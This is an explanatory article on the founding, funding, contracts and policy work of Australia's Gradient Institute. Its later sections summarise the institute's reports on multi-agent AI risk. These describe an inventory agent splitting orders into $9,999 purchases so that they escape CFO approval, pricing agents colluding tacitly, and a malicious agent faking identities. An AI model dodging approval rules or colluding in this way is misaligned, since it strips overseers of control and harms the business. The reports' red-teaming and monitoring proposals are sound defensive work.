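# The Founding and Funding of Australia's Gradient Institute

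## What the three founders committed in 2018

Gradient Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in Sydney, Australia. It studies the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI), advises governments and companies that use AI, and runs training. Three organisations announced its creation on 13 December 2018: Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the country's largest general insurer; Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency; and the University of Sydney.

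That day the founders gave the institute a purpose, a chief executive and a chief scientist, but they did not publish how much any founder would pay. This omission matters more than it would for most small research bodies, because one founder sells a product priced partly by the kind of system the institute examines, and the institute still works directly with insurers. The terms of the founding therefore affect how far outsiders can trust its advice, and only some of those terms are public.

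### Why an insurer wanted an AI ethics institute

A general insurer covers things such as houses and cars, rather than lives. It must quote a price before it knows what a customer will cost, so it collects rating factors (facts about the customer or the insured item, such as an address or the age of a car) and fits a statistical model to past claims. The model's estimate of the expected cost forms the core of the premium. On the day of the launch, iTnews' *IAG teams with Data61, USyd over AI ethics institute* reported that IAG was already using AI to calculate premiums. *Insurance Australia Group*, from MINT, a philosophy-led research group at the Australian National University (ANU), describes a later project with the company that covers product design and claims handling as well as pricing.

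If a company treated a group unfairly in the past, a model that learns from its records will tend to do the same. Deleting the sensitive fact from the records does not fix this, because other facts stand in for it. ZDNet's *Data61 leads new 'ethical' artificial intelligence institute* quoted Kathy Baxter, a researcher at the software company Salesforce, on how postcode and income together reveal a person's race in the United States. Addresses give an insurer useful information about the risk of floods and burglaries, but also about who lives there. How much of that information an insurer should use is partly a moral question, which more data will not settle.

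Julie Batch, the executive who spoke for IAG at the launch, had direct experience of the problem. She had been chief customer officer since December 2015, and her division had worked on the company's use of data and on revising its approach to pricing, according to Insurance Business' *Julie Batch, Chief customer officer, IAG*. IAG also had a reputational motive. Middlemiss (2018), in *IAG invests in AI ethics*, noted that consumers' trust in insurers had recently been seriously damaged, and reported Batch's suggestion that a commitment to ethical AI could help to secure fair practices in future. IAG therefore had something to gain from the institute's success beyond the public good, though this does not make its interest insincere.

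The other two founders had research reasons. Data61 was then about three years old. The CSIRO Staff Association, a union, traces it to National ICT Australia (NICTA), a computing research centre that began in 2002. The federal government announced in 2014 that it would stop funding NICTA, and CSIRO merged the centre with its own digital researchers to form Data61. Data61 was a unit of CSIRO with no separate legal existence, so only CSIRO could have made a binding promise in its name. Data61's chief executive, Adrian Turner, presented the institute as an example of how Data61 liked to work, with "porous organisational boundaries" between itself and its partners.

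Duncan Ivison, the university's deputy vice-chancellor, argued that an ethical framework for AI needs a deep understanding of what the technology can and cannot do, and that human needs should shape it first. His case for taking part was roughly that a large university has engineers and philosophers on the same campus.

### The promises of 13 December

The fullest text of the announcement is the University of Sydney's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence* (2018). It states the aim as a "world where all systems behave ethically", which iTnews called utopian. The founders listed five ways to pursue it: research, practice, policy advocacy, public awareness, and training for people who develop or use AI. Startup Daily's *Data61, IAG, and University of Sydney launch Gradient Institute to research ethics* (2018) adds that the institute would turn its findings into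 policy proposals, try to get decision-makers to adopt them, and encourage an informed public debate.

"Practice" was the unusual item. The founders wanted the institute to build ethical AI systems as well as write about them, and to release its tools as open-source code that any business or government could use and adapt. An early statement of purpose, preserved in the University of Sydney's staff biography *Bill Simpson-Young*, covers research, design, development and adoption. The announcement included no list of tools, no dates and no measure of success, so readers can check whether the institute did each kind of work but not whether it did as much as the founders intended.

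Bill Simpson-Young, the incoming chief executive, explained the technical idea with an example from recruitment. If an employer has seldom hired women for a job, a system that learns from its past decisions will find that successful applicants were mostly men, and may mark women down for that reason alone, even though nobody programmed it to. iTnews cited a case then in the news, an Amazon recruitment algorithm that had learned to rank women's résumés lower.

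Simpson-Young proposed building ethics into the system at the design stage. Its designers choose which past decisions it learns from, what it predicts and which errors count as serious, and they can consider fairness when making those choices. "We want the future to be better than the past," he said. He named retail, telecommunications and financial services as industries where such biases were already visible. Insurance is a financial service, but neither he nor Batch gave a worked example from insurance pricing, the case that one of the founders knew best.

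### Money, people, premises and name

The public record of what each founder put in covers people well but includes little of what would appear in a contract.

| | IAG | Data61 (CSIRO) | University of Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Joint funder; sum and term undocumented | Joint funder; sum and term undocumented | Joint funder; sum and term undocumented |
| People | Chief scientist, from its subsidiary Ambiata | Chief executive | Nobody named at the launch |
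| Premises | None documented | None documented | Present office on campus; rent and 2018 arrangements undocumented |
| Name | Founding partner and "lead partner" | Founding partner | Founding partner |

The university's release does not include the amount of money committed or the number of years it would cover. CSIRO (2018) issued its own version of the text, also without a figure. Middlemiss's headline on the launch has IAG "investing" in AI ethics, but the article includes no amount. Launch coverage in iTnews, ZDNet and Startup Daily also gave no amount.

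The table's entries for joint funding rest on one undated page, MINT's *Gradient Institute*, where the ANU group writes that IAG, the university and Data61 fund the institute together. MINT is a research partner of the institute and was well placed to know, but it was not a founder, and it gives no amounts or shares. It also does not distinguish cash from support in kind. A founder could fairly call itself a funder if it only kept paying the salary of someone it had lent to the institute. The institute's accounts do not supply the missing details, because CivicGraph's *GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD*, which republishes returns to the charity regulator, the Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission (ACNC), has no figures from before 2020.

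The founders' contribution of people is much clearer. Simpson-Young had been Data61's director of engineering and design, in charge of 100 people with backgrounds in data science, engineering and design, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young*. Some of their work was on what he called ethically aware machine learning, so part of the institute's original programme came with him. He may have begun handing over his post before the launch, since ZDNet described another Data61 employee, Hilary Cinis, as acting director of engineering and design in an interview from the organisation's 2018 conference. However, she may only have been covering for him while he was on leave.

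Tiberio Caetano, the chief scientist, came from IAG's side. He had co-founded Ambiata, an analytics company that IAG bought in 2014 and owned outright. According to Gradient Institute's *Tiberio Caetano*, he led the design of Ambiata's algorithms for automating decisions at insurers, banks, telecommunications companies, retailers and media businesses. These industries overlap heavily with those Simpson-Young singled out for biased systems. Caetano's years of building the kind of systems he would now examine were a strong qualification for the job, but they also tied him closely to IAG, the lead partner.

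The release describes Simpson-Young as moving from Data61, but it lists Caetano's post at Ambiata as current and does not mention his leaving it. His present biography lists the post as a past one. No document records when he left IAG's payroll or whether the company covered his salary for a time.

Simpson-Young and Caetano had different employers, but both had worked at NICTA, Simpson-Young on its executive team and Caetano as the head of its machine learning research. A third co-founder, Lachlan McCalman, does not appear in the 2018 release. Gradient Institute's *Our Team* lists him as a former chief technology officer. The same page includes two University of Sydney academics, Kimberlee Weatherall in law and Kalervo Gulson in arts and social sciences, but it does not date their involvement, so they cannot count as part of what the university brought in 2018.

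The university's clearest contribution today is office space at the Sydney Knowledge Hub, in the Merewether Building on its campus, where the institute has its headquarters. The launch release did not mention premises, and the institute does not state the terms on which it occupies them. Space in central Sydney would be a substantial gift to an organisation of this size if it were free or cheap, but not if the institute pays market rent.

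All three founders lent their names, which gave credibility to a new body without publications. A national science agency and an old university vouched for the science, and a large company vouched for its practical use. Only IAG was called "lead partner". (iTnews gave the title to Batch personally, apparently by mistake.) The term suggests that IAG contributed the most, but the founders did not define it, and it could equally mean that IAG had organised the venture.

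Batch said that IAG wanted to be an early adopter of the institute's techniques and tools to give its customers better experiences. The tools were to be open source, so IAG's competitors could use them too, and the company did not appear to be buying anything exclusive. As a lead partner, it might become familiar with the tools before its rivals did, and perhaps have a say in which ones the institute built first. The announcement did not cover whether IAG would have such a say, but Batch stressed that the institute would be independent and invited other organisations to join and contribute to its research.

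### The company and its members

Sources disagree about when the institute was founded because it was announced in 2018 but became a legal entity in 2019. MINT uses the earlier year, and Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report* uses the later one. Stoago's *What does GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD do for the Australian Government?*, which draws on the official company register, gives the date of incorporation as 20 February 2019. CivicGraph dates the institute's registration as a charity to 19 February, the day before it was incorporated, so one of the two sites is presumably off by a day.

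The company therefore came into existence ten weeks after the launch. On 13 December, Gradient Institute Ltd could not yet sign an agreement or open a bank account, so anything the founders had committed by then was committed to one another or to the two men they had chosen to run the institute. A written agreement among the three, if one exists, would probably answer most of the questions about money and terms, but they did not publish one with the announcement.

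Stoago records the institute as a public company, and the institute reports that it has no shareholders. This suggests that it is a company limited by guarantee, the usual form for an Australian charity of this kind. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails, and none can take a profit from it. The *Constitution* (2023) of Science in Australia Gender Equity, a comparable body, names the founding members in a schedule and bars the company from giving them its surplus assets when it closes.

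Members still have power. The notes to the *Constitution* (2021) of Nightingale Communities, a housing nonprofit, explain that its members are not owners but can vote at the annual meeting, ask for the accounts, appoint and re-elect directors, and amend the constitution except for the clauses that make Nightingale a nonprofit. The right to appoint directors matters more in a company with only a handful of members, where two or three votes can decide who runs the board.

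How far this applies to Gradient Institute depends on its constitution. The institute's website names its "foundation members" but does not describe their rights. They may be legal members with votes, or the phrase may be an honorary title for early supporters. Batch is now a non-executive member of the board, but that alone does not show whether IAG has a right to appoint a director.

Gradient Institute lists IAG and the University of Sydney as its foundation members, but not Data61, which was a founding partner in 2018. Its homepage, *Science-based clarity in an uncertain AI landscape*, includes Data61 only in a longer list of organisations that trust the institute, alongside banks, regulators and charities. The institute gives no reason, and it is not clear whether Data61 gave up a membership or never held one. The two organisations were still working together in 2025, on ways to measure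 how capable AI models are at cyberattack and defence. Data61 staff also reviewed drafts of the institute's 2025 report on the risks of systems made up of several AI agents.

Turner, who had committed Data61 to the institute, left Data61 in September 2019 (Bushell-Embling, 2019, *Data61 announces departure of CEO*). Data61 has since lost its separate place within CSIRO, or is about to. In April 2026 the news site InnovationAus reported that CSIRO would merge Data61 with its manufacturing researchers in a new unit called Technology. A CSIRO spokesperson confirmed the merger, and management expected the new unit to start in May. The CSIRO Staff Association, the union that reprinted the article, counts about 120 departures from Data61 in the previous two years, a figure the spokesperson would not confirm.

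## How the institute has been paid for since 2019

IAG continued to fund the institute after the launch. In its report on 2025, Gradient Institute credits the insurer with "significant financial grant support" since the founding and says this commitment underpins its capacity to do research independently. This confirms that IAG gave money, which the launch documents left unclear, though it may also have given staff time. The institute does not state the amount or whether IAG pays every year, and it attributes no money to the University of Sydney, its other foundation member.

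"Significant" could mean a tenth of the institute's income or most of it. The institute's returns to the charity regulator set only a very loose upper limit on the figure.

### Revenue and spending, 2020 to 2023

CivicGraph's *Accountability Brief* (2026) has figures from four years of these returns. CivicGraph compiles its profiles automatically and tells readers to check important claims against the original registers. It also rounds revenue and spending to the nearest A$100,000, so the shares below are approximate.

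| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A$2.5m | A$2.2m | A$2.4m | A$2.0m |
| Spending | A$2.0m | A$1.9m | A$2.0m | A$2.0m |
| Surplus or deficit | A$519,000 | A$333,000 | A$342,000 | −A$10,072 |
| Revenue from government | A$447,000 | A$411,000 | A$269,000 | A$230,000 |
| Government share of revenue | 18% | 19% | 11% | 11–12% |
| Revenue from everyone else | A$2.1m | A$1.8m | A$2.1m | A$1.8m |
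| Staff (full-time equivalent) | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

In 2020 government supplied A$447,000 of the institute's income of about A$2.5 million, or 18%. In 2023 it supplied A$230,000 of about A$2.0 million, or between 11% and 12%. From 2020 to 2023 the institute took in roughly A$9.1 million, of which A$1.36 million came from government and A$7.7 million from other sources.

IAG is the only funder that the institute singles out for support since the founding. The A$7.7 million is only an upper limit on IAG's support, because it also includes fees from other companies, gifts, bank interest and any cash from the university. The institute has assisted Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, since 2021, so the bank's fees probably fall in three of the four years. IAG is both a benefactor and a client, so even a complete list of its payments might mix grants with fees for work it ordered. CivicGraph's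 figures do not break the money down by funder.

CivicGraph lists only A$15,000 in donations to the institute in 2023, compared with revenue of A$2.0 million. If IAG paid a significant grant that year, the institute must have recorded it under another heading, as charities often do when a grant comes with agreed work attached. Or IAG may have paid little or nothing in 2023, which the phrase "since the founding" does not rule out.

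Spending stayed close to A$2 million a year, while revenue was at first well above that. The institute's total assets grew from A$727,000 in 2020 to A$1.6 million in 2023, enough for almost ten months of spending if it owed nothing. These assets gave it some protection against the loss of any one funder. The surpluses ended in 2023, when government payments fell by only A$39,000 from the year before but revenue from other sources fell by about A$350,000. A founder may have reduced its grant, or a large client may have finished a project.

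The institute had 7.2 full-time-equivalent staff in 2023. CivicGraph also lists 16 to 20 volunteers a year, whose time is a further subsidy that does not appear as revenue. Spending in 2023 came to about A$280,000 per full-time-equivalent employee, so a grant or contract of a few hundred thousand dollars pays for roughly one person for a year, including a share of the overheads.

### Advice and training for companies

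The institute works for companies that use AI products but does not sell such products itself. Gradient Institute's *Advisory & Guidance* offers help at every stage from the first strategic decisions to running a finished system, along with confidential sessions for senior leaders who do not need a formal engagement. Its courses on generative AI last two hours, half a day or a full day. They teach organisations how large language models (the systems behind chatbots) work, how they go wrong and how to control the risks. The institute does not advertise its prices for either service.

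The institute's income cannot be worked out from its activity figures. In 2025 it delivered 45 education sessions, advised 15 startups and worked directly with more than 40 organisations, but some of the sessions were free to attend. It also supplied partner organisations with six editions of a report on emerging developments in AI, but has not said whether they paid for them.

The institute is a partner on two Linkage grants, which the Australian Research Council awards for university research with outside organisations. One of them, on insurance, also involves IAG. These grants probably bring the institute less money than they might appear to. The council normally pays them to a university, and partners are expected to contribute to the project, so a partnership can cost an organisation money.

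### Federal contracts

Government purchases are more fully recorded than private ones, and the records run to 2026. They come from AusTender, the federal register of contracts, but the versions republished by the two aggregators differ.

Stoago gives a total of 19 contracts worth A$1.7 million since 2020, but its table by year adds up to 21 contracts worth about A$1.8 million. The two extra contracts are almost certainly the newest, both from April 2026, because Stoago's breakdown by agency omits them and their combined value matches the gap to within rounding. The federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR), which leads much of Australia's AI policy, paid A$75,000 to sponsor the 2026 AI Safety Forum, and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission bought A$44,000 of training.

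The higher count still includes a probable duplicate. CivicGraph lists one DISR contract, CON010220, twice, with the same start date and the same value of A$163,000. Stoago gives the two entries different titles, one for "AI Training" and one for specialist education and training, which could happen if the department republished the contract after amending it. Counting it once leaves 20 contracts worth about A$1.63 million:

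| Agency | Contracts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 5 | A$814,000 |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 5 | A$484,000 |
| Department of Defence | 5 | A$194,000 |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission | 2 | A$73,000 |
| Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission | 1 | A$44,000 |
| Attorney-General's Department | 1 | A$15,000 |
| Services Australia | 1 | A$11,000 |

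CivicGraph also double-counts A$270,000 from DISR for research on the risks of AI agents that interact across organisations. It records the money once as a grant and once as a contract that ran from February to June 2026, and includes both in its total of A$1.3 million in government funding. The award was probably a purchase, since its contract number is in the same series as the department's other contracts with the institute. A list for 2025–26 from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) covers both grants and purchases worth A$100,000 or more, but it has no entry for the institute, not even for the A$163,000 training contract, so it does not show which kind of award this was.

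DISR accounts for half of the corrected total. It bought research as well as training. In August 2025 the institute published a report on multi-agent systems that DISR had funded, probably through an A$110,000 contract that ran from March to June that year. The A$270,000 contract extended this work.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and the Department of Defence together account for another 41%. They are less expected customers for an institute that began with fairness in automated decisions. They mostly bought training, including under a A$220,000 contract with the directorate that appears to date from 2023. The institute's report on 2025 lists DISR and the New South Wales government among the agencies it worked with, but not the directorate or the Department of Defence.

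Of the 21 contracts in Stoago's count, agencies awarded 14 by limited tender, in which a buyer approaches chosen suppliers instead of inviting bids from anyone. Limited tenders are common for small or specialised purchases, but they mean that most of these contracts depended on officials already knowing the institute and thinking well of it.

From 2020 to 2023 the institute reported A$1.36 million in government revenue, but the federal contracts dated to those years were worth only A$254,000. Part of the difference must lie outside AusTender, the federal contract register. The register does not cover state governments, and federal agencies have to report a contract only when it reaches a set value, according to the Department of Finance's *Arrangements not to be reported on AusTender (not considered a procurement)*. Some of the difference may also be money from Data61, one of the founders.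 Data61 is part of CSIRO, a federal agency, so the institute could have counted any cash from it as government revenue. This is a guess, though it would fit both the fall in government revenue after 2021 and Data61's absence from the present list of foundation members.

Federal agencies began buying much more from the institute around the time the accounts end. They signed three contracts in the four years to 2023, then six in 2024 (A$389,000), seven in 2025 (A$547,000, excluding the duplicate) and four in the first months of 2026 (A$443,000). If the institute's revenue in 2025 was still about A$2.0 million and it earned the full value of that year's contracts in 2025, federal contracts alone supplied just over a quarter of its income. The 2023 share of 11% to 12% is therefore a poor guide to how much the institute depends on government now.

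### Gifts and philanthropic grants

Donations made up less than 1% of revenue in 2023. The best-documented donation came from Cadent, an Australian technology studio that puts more than half of its annual profits into charities and causes such as AI safety. Cadent's press release of 9 November 2023, carried in Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023), gives no amount, and neither does Gradient Institute's notice of the gift.

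Cadent funded three months of work by a doctoral student whom the institute supervised. The student was to investigate how people could use large language models to manipulate others for commercial, political or criminal ends, look for technical defences, and produce a paper by mid-2024. The project was short, so the sum was probably small. Cadent gave at most A$15,000, the total donations recorded in the institute's 2023 accounts, if those accounts ran to December. Australian accounts usually end in June, however, in which case the gift would belong to the following year and could have been larger.

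Open Philanthropy, an American funder with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, recommended a grant of $20,000 for the 2024 Australian AI Safety Forum. Longterm Wiki's *Gradient Institute — Australian AI Safety Forum* (2026) dates the grant to October 2024 and gives the amount in US dollars. This grant and DISR's larger sponsorship of the 2026 forum were both for events, so neither gave the institute much freedom to choose its own research.

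Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, has funded two larger programmes. The institute has not published the size of either grant. The first programme helped Australian nonprofits and social enterprises use AI responsibly. Gradient Institute's *AI for Socially Responsible Impact* (2024), slides from that December, offered qualifying organisations free training, help with AI strategy, assessments of their systems and workshops on new uses. Many nonprofits have few technical staff and tight budgets, and would have struggled to pay commercial rates for this help.

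When the active phase ended, Gradient Institute (2025) reported that the programme had supported 138 organisations in Australia and New Zealand over the past year. Its later report on 2025 counts more than 140 nonprofits, and over 350 people at eight webinars. Most organisations received teaching through the webinars or three online modules, and only three had hands-on support to try out the institute's templates for governing AI. Both reports measure how many organisations and people the programme reached. The institute's only evidence of changed practice is its statement that some nonprofits, particularly those with in-depth support, had taken steps to adopt responsible methods.

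The templates outlasted the programme and became the basis for some that the National AI Centre (NAIC), a federal body within DISR that helps organisations adopt AI, later issued to businesses across Australia. Google.org thus paid for early work on material that the government later used, and the institute could offer the NAIC a set of templates it had already tried out with nonprofits.

None of this appears in the accounts for 2020 to 2023, because the nonprofit programme began around mid-2024. Google.org has since supported a second programme, which the institute launched in January 2026 to improve public understanding of AI. It pays for educational events and resources, and for discussions among people from different sectors.

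## From algorithmic fairness to AI risk and national policy

In 2018, Gradient Institute's founders talked about biased recruitment algorithms, and their stated aim was a world in which all systems behave ethically. The research that DISR buys from the institute today has little to do with those algorithms. The institute's *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit* states its present aim, which is to ensure that the changes AI brings to society benefit everyone. The institute's role is to supply the "rigorous, calibrated understanding" that governments, companies and communities need.

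Since its founding, the institute's aim has shifted from how machines behave to how well people understand them. It continues four of its five original activities, namely research, training, public awareness and policy advocacy. It has mostly stopped the fifth, "practice", which meant building ethical systems. The institute still mentions its staff's experience of building ethically aware systems, but the open-source material it reports for 2025 is a set of governance templates, not software.

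The wording seems to be new. In September 2025, *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* still described Gradient Institute as working "to build safety, ethics, accountability and transparency into AI systems". The institute's work had begun to change about two years earlier. In mid-2023 it published a long guide to ordinary business uses of AI and, at almost the same time, began warning the government about the most advanced models.

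### Twenty-six practices for responsible AI

Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, wrote the guide for the NAIC, which CSIRO then ran. Australia has eight voluntary principles for ethical AI, but a principle such as "fairness" does not tell a business what to do. The authors therefore recommended 26 practices:

| Principle | Practices |
|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Elicit potential impacts; assess them; set ethical objectives |
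| Human-centred values | Design for human autonomy; achieve outcomes ethically; incorporate diversity |
| Fairness | Decide what fairness means in context; measure it; mitigate unfair impacts |
| Privacy protection and security | Consult experts; guard against attacks; collect less personal information; consider privacy-preserving models |
| Reliability and safety | Curate datasets; run pilot studies; monitor and evaluate continuously |
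| Transparency and explainability | Make appropriate disclosures; enable external scrutiny; offer appropriate explanations |
| Contestability | Understand the obligations; have people review contested decisions; support those affected |
| Accountability | Raise awareness; assign roles; commission independent audits; create positive incentives |

For each practice, the authors specify who should carry it out, at what stage, and which tools can help. They also distinguish an AI model from an AI system. A model might predict how well an offer will persuade a customer, while the system chooses the offers and sends them by text message. The model's errors cause harm only when the system acts on them, so a company cannot judge fairness from the model's accuracy alone. A company that buys its AI from a vendor is still accountable for what the system does, so it cannot leave fairness to the vendor.

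Australia's federal, state and territory governments drew on the guide for a joint framework on their own use of AI, according to Gradient Institute's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government*. The framework also highlights a paper on algorithmic bias that the institute wrote with the Australian Human Rights Commission and others.

The 26 practices suit a system with one purpose and one owner, such as a model that prices insurance. They are harder to apply to software that works through a long task by itself and exchanges messages with other software doing the same.

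### Agents that work alone but fail together

An AI agent of this kind is a large language model joined to software that lets it use tools, keep records and act on the results of its earlier actions. The DISR-funded report of August 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, examines what can go wrong when an organisation runs several such agents together.

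"Governed" means one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. The agents share communication systems and rules on access and resources, and all are authenticated members of a trusted network. A personnel agent that asks the same company's IT agent to set up an account for a new employee is in a governed system, but an agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent is not. The authors deliberately chose the easier case, and argue that even here "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six failure modes and illustrate each with an invented case.

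Cascading reliability failures start with one agent's error. Language models have uneven abilities, so an agent may analyse a market expertly and then misread a simple chart. In the paper's example, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A person would probably have queried the figure, but each agent accepts the previous one's output without checking it.

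Communication between AI agents can fail even when every message is true. For example, after a power cut, an agent that manages the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it will not fail again at its present load. A public communications agent takes this to mean "fixed" and announces that residents may use power normally. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout.

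Monoculture collapse comes from building agents on the same or similar models, which gives them the same blind spots. If five fraud-detection agents share a model that misclassifies a new kind of scam, all five will approve it, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation. Buying models from different companies helps only partly, because developers often train them on overlapping data.

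Conformity bias also produces false agreement, but it develops while the agents interact. For example, one agent on a panel planning a product launch argues for social media advertising, and the others elaborate on the idea instead of comparing it with trade shows or business partnerships. Testers can tell the two problems apart by questioning the agents separately, which should reduce errors from conformity but will not remove those from a shared model.

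Deficient theory of mind is a failure to predict what other agents know or will do. For example, a sales agent correctly forecasts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles. The inventory agent orders enough to meet demand at current prices, but the pricing agent raises prices by 250%, and customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive.

Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents have conflicting goals, and they can cause problems even if neither agent makes a mistake. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with two agents. One manages inventory and scores well when products are available, while the other manages cash flow and scores well when little money is tied up in unsold stock. A manager could test either agent alone and reasonably approve it.

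When the two agents operate together, the inventory agent detects that a product sometimes sells out and raises its orders to keep three months of stock. The cash-flow agent delays the orders. The inventory agent then marks every order "critical", and the cash-flow agent starts requiring the chief financial officer to approve anything above $10,000. The inventory agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999, so an order worth about $50,000 becomes five that no executive sees. Both agents keep meeting their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts and has too much of some products and too little of others.

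Checking each agent against its own target would miss this failure. The authors suggest simulating several months of purchasing and recording the company's overall profit alongside the two agents' scores. A separate language model could classify changes to orders as cooperative, adversarial or rule-dodging. If split orders became more common while both scores held steady, that would warn the company of the failure.

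### Gathering evidence in stages

Simulation is only the start of the paper's method. The paper organises the method around validity, which is roughly whether a test measures what it claims to measure and whether the result will hold in real use. Since no single test of a multi-agent system does well by this standard, the paper recommends four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to a little more potential harm.

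Testers begin with simple simulations, in which the actual agents act in a virtual environment with the prompts and tools they will have once deployed. They run each simulation many times, because the same agents can behave differently under identical conditions. They then move to a realistic but isolated "sandbox", then to a small pilot with extra human supervision, and finally to full deployment with continuous monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, the organisation should find out why before continuing. Close supervision during the pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people step back.

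To allow for the gap between simulation and reality, the paper proposes multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If agents fail in 2% of simulated runs and the testers choose a factor of five, they should plan for failures 10% of the time. The paper advises a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation but gives no formula. A safety factor doesn't help with a failure that never occurred in simulation, because any multiple of zero is zero. For rare failures, the paper recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately cause trouble, for example by withholding information from one agent or inserting a faulty one.

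The authors acknowledge that this work is immature. They had almost no data on failures in real organisations, which have good reasons not to disclose them, and they did not test their method on a working system. They cover how failures happen and how to estimate their likelihood, but leave each organisation to judge the damage and choose most of the remedies. They also focused more on incompetent agents than deceptive ones, because they judged that incompetence caused most of the risk to organisations at the time. That judgement soon became outdated. In a 2026 explainer, Gradient Institute described agents inside leading AI companies that were meant to work alone but found one another and began to cooperate without explicit instruction.

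Even so, Gradient Institute says that major Australian organisations have used the report in governance checklists, that a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, has cited it extensively, and that the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, the leading international review of the field, refers to it. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explained the six failure modes to a business audience in *When your AI system has a crew of agents on board*. The reference in the international report is reasonable evidence of influence, but not fully independent, because the institute also contributed to that edition and reviewed several complete drafts.

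### Agents that belong to different organisations

DISR commissioned a sequel on the harder case. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), published that August, divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The first, "singular governance", is the situation the team had already studied. Under "federated governance", several organisations let their agents interact under agreed rules. In "open environments", agents interact on the public internet with no central authority.

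An organisation can do less by itself at each successive tier. Two companies' pricing agents may each learn that a $1 rise brings a matching rise from the other, and end up fixing prices without exchanging messages or being told to collude. Neither company can see the whole pattern from its own records, so the participants need to pool their monitoring data and agree on when to halt trading. In an open environment, one malicious agent can register many identities that vouch for each other. The remedy is a reliable way to trace agents to their owners, but the infrastructure for this is not widely established. Until it is, an organisation can restrict its agents to narrow tasks or let them deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards.

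The sequel also draws on a real case, which appears in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary for general readers. In a public experiment, an agent referred to a contact list that had never existed. A second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted. They all tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover. This is one incident in an experiment, but it closely resembles the cascades and false consensus that the original described only as hypothetical a year earlier.

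The authors identify who can act on each risk and where nobody can, but they make no policy recommendations. The institute has made many such recommendations elsewhere.

### The Guidance for AI Adoption

The institute's best claim to have influenced policy is the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which it helped to write. According to Gradient Institute, the NAIC engaged it in July 2025 to develop guidance that any Australian business could use. The government released the guidance that October, with six essential practices, a model AI policy, a screening tool and a template for keeping a register of AI systems. According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, the practices set baseline expectations for risk assessment, human oversight and accountability.

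Six practices are much easier for a small company to absorb than the 26 from 2023. The government's main website for businesses offers the guidance as official advice, and public vocational colleges teach from it. The institute noted in *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* that it had also contributed to the earlier Voluntary AI Safety Standard.

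The institute's broader figures are harder to assess. It says it shaped 80% of the federal government's AI guides for industry, but does not list the guides or explain what counts as shaping one. It also counts more than 27,000 "interactions" with guidance materials, which could range from a glance at a web page to a full reading. Readers are not required to follow the guidance.

### The campaign for an AI Safety Institute

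Gradient Institute had been asking for a more ambitious policy since July 2023, when it responded to a DISR discussion paper. It objected that the government's proposed approach ignored the dangers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It wanted existing laws to cover particular uses of AI, such as lending or recruitment. For frontier models, it proposed an expert government body that would help regulators, advise ministers, and create and perhaps enforce new rules.

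The institute made four formal submissions, wrote a paper with the advocacy group Good Ancestors and presented the case to DISR in person. In its September 2025 submission, it told the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, that conventional regulation suits some kinds of AI but not the most advanced. Those systems develop abilities unpredictably and have no single purpose, and scientists don't understand well how they work.

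On 25 November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR). IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* gives its budget as A$29.9 million, or about A$7.5 million a year over four years. DISR (2025) listed technical assessments, international engagement and published research among its tasks. Under the national AI plan that followed, the institute advises existing regulators, which remain responsible for harms in their own fields (DISR, *Keep Australians safe*).

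This gave Gradient Institute about half of what it had proposed. The government created a body to provide expert advice and relied on existing law for particular uses, but gave the body no power to make or enforce rules for frontier models. In the same plan, it decided against the mandatory guardrails it had been considering for high-risk uses.

It is unclear how much of this was Gradient Institute's doing. *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), from Australians for AI Safety, credits calls from the whole Australian AI safety community, also dating from 2023. The group's spokesperson was Greg Sadler, the head of Good Ancestors. *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, notes that the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada already had such bodies.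 Australia would probably have followed them eventually without Gradient Institute, which acknowledges that many organisations contributed. Gradient Institute's persistence may have affected the timing or design of the Australian body, but the government's descriptions of that body do not establish whether it did.

The new body started slowly. In March, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) complained in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that the plan amounted to little more than a single dot point, after the government had also dropped a proposed advisory group of AI experts. According to the research centre ADM+S, Singapore spends about A$11 million a year on its equivalent, Canada has allocated about A$50 million over five years, and Britain committed about A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. By July, the government had appointed a general manager. That month, Henry Fraser,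 a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, told the university that most of the latest official priorities on AI safety were old initiatives the government had previously neglected.

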